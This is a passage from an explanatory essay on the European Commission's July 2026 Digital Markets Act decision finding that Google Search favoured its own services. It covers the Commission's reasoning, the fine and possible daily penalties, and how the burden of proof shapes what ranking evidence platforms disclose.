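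The two readings differ less for a shop than for a search engine. If a shop ranks every kettle by the same formula, with no hidden bonus for its own products, its own kettle can come first without getting better treatment. Amazon described its ranking in roughly these terms in March 2024, although its own brands had dropped in its results five months earlier. A box that only Google's own service can fill is different, because competitors can't appear in it however relevant they are.

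### The decision of July 2026

In its decision of 23 July 2026 in *Case DMA.100193*, the European Commission found that Google Search favoured Alphabet's services for comparing products, flights, trains and accommodation, and for finding local places. It reached the same conclusion about maps, translation, sports results and games. It imposed a fine of €460 million.

PPC Land's *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* (2026) describes the reasoning in the text of the decision, which the Commission published in September. The Commission had to establish that Alphabet offered a service distinct from Google Search on the results page, that other companies offered similar services there, and that Alphabet treated its own service more favourably than theirs.

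The Commission treated a box on the page as a distinct service if users could do more with it than search the web, such as compare hotel offers by price and start a booking. A box also counted as distinct if Google filled it from a preselected group of sources instead of searching, in principle, all websites. To judge whether Google treated a service more favourably, the Commission looked at how often Google displayed each service, how much information it included, whether it added pictures, and what users could do there.

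| Alphabet's argument | The Commission's answer |
|---|---|
| Search results can take any form, including direct answers, so these boxes are search results | Results can take any form, but a box that does other tasks or uses preselected sources is a separate service |
| Only evidence of what users expect and do can show that they use a box for a different purpose | The purpose depends on what the box does, not on what users say in surveys |
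| Another company's service is similar only if users see it as an alternative | Similarity depends on the services' tasks and functions |
| The Commission has no evidence of harm to competitors, suppliers or users | The Act doesn't require any, and less prominence may itself be a disadvantage |
| The changes of March 2024 were enough to comply | They don't make up for the prominence of Alphabet's own boxes |

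Alphabet wanted evidence of what users want from a results page and whether the page serves them badly, which auditors struggle to produce. The Commission answered that the Act did not require such evidence. It relied instead on how the page looked and worked, where the contents of each box came from, and which companies Google allowed into each box. Alphabet had supplied some of this information in response to four formal requests.

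The box of product adverts shows why Google's own relevance checks didn't help it. Enough adverts must first pass thresholds for relevance and quality, and the eligible ones then compete in an auction. The box must then outperform the text adverts Google could show instead. Google can truthfully say that relevance affects whether the box appears, but the last step compares the box with text adverts, not with a similar box from a competing comparison service.

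Competitors can bid for places in Google's box on behalf of merchants. The Commission didn't accept this as equal treatment, because a company that is required, without good reason, to become Google's business partner to gain equal prominence becomes a supplier to Google's service. Similarly, if the kettle shop let Alder's maker sell parts for the house kettle, Alder still couldn't rank first.

The games box is a harder case. Someone who types "play solitaire" gets a playable game made by Google, and a more relevant answer is hard to think of. The Commission still counted the box as favouritism because games sites don't get a similar one. A survey showing that people enjoy Google's game wouldn't have changed that finding.

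The rule may still help to find out which game is better, because equal access would create evidence that the case lacked. Nobody can run an outcome-based test if only Google's game appears in the box. If Google let a competitor's game appear there in half of the searches, an auditor could compare how many people started each game and how many finished it.

### Whether compliance makes search worse

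Kirkwood reports that Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, responded, "Regulation should improve products, not make them worse." Alphabet (2025) had already told the Commission in a consultation that complying with the Act had degraded some of its services. The company said it had proposed more than 40 solutions on Article 6(5) and held over 300 meetings with industry, without reaching agreement on how its results should look.

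Google's claim that search has become worse is about relevance or satisfaction, so Google also needs a measure to support it. Google made the March 2024 changes for Europe, so it could compare European searches with searches elsewhere. Suppose the share of people who repeat a hotel search rose from 20% to 23% in Europe and from 20% to 21% in countries without the changes. The changes would then account for about two of the three points, provided nothing else had affected Europe differently. Google has the data for this comparison, and it could also ask its quality raters to grade the old and new pages.

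Even a clear decline would not show whether the law or Google's way of complying had caused it. The Commission let Alphabet either give similar services the same prominence as its own or remove the prominence of its own. Google has reported removing its Flights box from the results page. A traveller who liked the box is worse off if nothing replaces it, but she might have been better off if the box had stayed and she could have switched to another company's flight search. The Yelp-linked experiment on Google's map box suggests, despite its weaknesses, that opening a box to other companies doesn't have to make it less appealing.

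Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition commissioner, said the best products should succeed because they are better, not because of who owns them. The decision was narrower than that principle, since the Commission never tried to determine which products were best.

Google had 60 days from notification to comply, or until about 21 September 2026 counting from the date of the decision. In its announcement, the Commission described changes that Google was testing for its free shopping, hotel and flight results as "substantial progress towards compliance". But the decision itself concerned the changes of March 2024, which Alphabet hadn't altered since. Rail, airline and hospitality associations wrote in CER's *Joint Industry Statement* (2026) that "how compliance will work in practice" remained unresolved. The Commission left AI Overviews out of the decision and says that discussions about them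 will continue (European Commission, 2026).

The fine was about 0.13% of Alphabet's annual turnover, but continued non-compliance could cost much more. The Commission can impose a further penalty of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay. On 2025 turnover of about €356.5 billion, the maximum is

0.05 × €356.5 billion / 365 ≈ €49 million a day,

so ten days at that rate would exceed the original fine. The Commission would need to adopt another decision first.

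dpa-AFX's *EU Fines Google Under Digital Markets Act* (2026) reports that Google said on the day of the announcement that it was reviewing whether to appeal. Hindustan Times' *Google Appeals EU Requests on Android AI Access, Search Data Sharing* reports appeals against two other orders under the Act, about opening Android to competing AI services and sharing search data.

### How the burden changes the evidence

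If the amount of evidence were fixed, moving the burden of proof would only replace one kind of mistake with another. Suppose regulators are investigating 100 rankings, of which 50 serve users well and 50 don't. Outside evidence settles 20 cases of each kind correctly, leaving 30 good rankings and 30 bad ones in doubt. If the accuser bears the burden, the regulators wrongly clear the 30 bad rankings. If the platform bears it and has no evidence to add, they wrongly condemn the 30 good ones.

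Platforms do have evidence to add, however, and the burden of proof affects whether they disclose it. When the accuser has to prove her case, a platform with a bad ranking is safest releasing nothing. Amazon's refusal to give Congress the records behind its explanation was consistent with this incentive, although a company may also have honest reasons for confidentiality. If the burden is on the platform instead, one with a good ranking benefits from opening its records. ComplexDiscovery therefore expects ranking configurations and records of experiments to become potential evidence under the Act.

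The next table shows what might happen to the 60 doubtful cases.

| Who has to prove what | Good rankings condemned | Bad rankings cleared |
|---|---|---|
| The accuser must prove that the ranking is bad | 0 | 30 |
| The platform must prove that it is good, and 24 of the 30 good ones can | 6 | 0 |
| The same, but regulators accept the proof in only 6 cases | 24 | 0 |
| As in the second row, but 12 bad rankings pass on a flattering metric | 6 | 12 |

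In the second row, putting the burden on the platform is the better rule unless condemning a good ranking does more than five times as much harm as clearing a bad one. In the third row, that threshold falls to 1.25 times (30/24). The case for shifting the burden therefore depends heavily on whether a platform with a good ranking can prove it, so Peitz's request for guidance on evidence matters. A regulator who rejects every measure of relevance as self-serving gives an honest platform little reason to disclose one.

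To guard against the opposite danger, shown in the last row, regulators should ask the platform to name its measure before anyone sees the results. They should also ask for evidence that the measure is valid, as the Australian court did with Trivago's "landing page score". Haupt's protocol would go further by testing the platform's predictions.

The Commission's decision on Google doesn't fit neatly into this table, because Google had to demonstrate equal treatment, not relevance. Such a rule makes a platform reveal who can enter a box and on what terms. It gives the platform much less reason to reveal whether users are satisfied with the box, since their satisfaction wouldn't excuse unequal access. According to Kirkwood, Google's compliance report lists relevance, expertise, trustworthiness and usability among its ranking factors. An auditor would need more than this list to test whether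 a particular box deserved its place.

ICLE objects that calling conduct self-preferencing lets authorities avoid the evidence that competition law normally requires. It argues that companies often combine services because doing so is efficient, and that the idea of self-preferencing has no obvious limit. Höppner's guidelines lend some support to the point about limits, because he counts even a calculation on the results page as a separate service. Someone who types "17 × 23" wants the answer, 391, and would gain little from being offered several calculators.

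Defenders of the ban can answer that today's users aren't the only people who matter. Peitz points out that if a gatekeeper makes other companies' better products less visible, those companies have less reason to develop them. Google's hotel box might be the best available partly because nobody expects to recover the cost of building a better one. A survey of current users can't detect this loss, since they can't compare the box with a service that doesn't exist. The argument is much stronger for hotel search, where companies invest in data and compete on features, than for multiplication. Peitz therefore wants economic analysis to help decide how far the ban reaches and whether a remedy is proportionate.

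An intermediate rule would divide the burden of proof. The accuser would have to show that the platform treats its own items differently, which she can often do without measuring relevance. The platform would then have to justify the difference with a measure it had committed to beforehand. The kettle shop could keep its kettle in first place if it had promised to rank by the share of buyers who keep their purchase, and its records showed that the house kettle did best. If it had reserved first place without checking, it would lose, even if the house kettle later turned out to deserve the position. The shop could avoid that result by testing its kettle against the others first.
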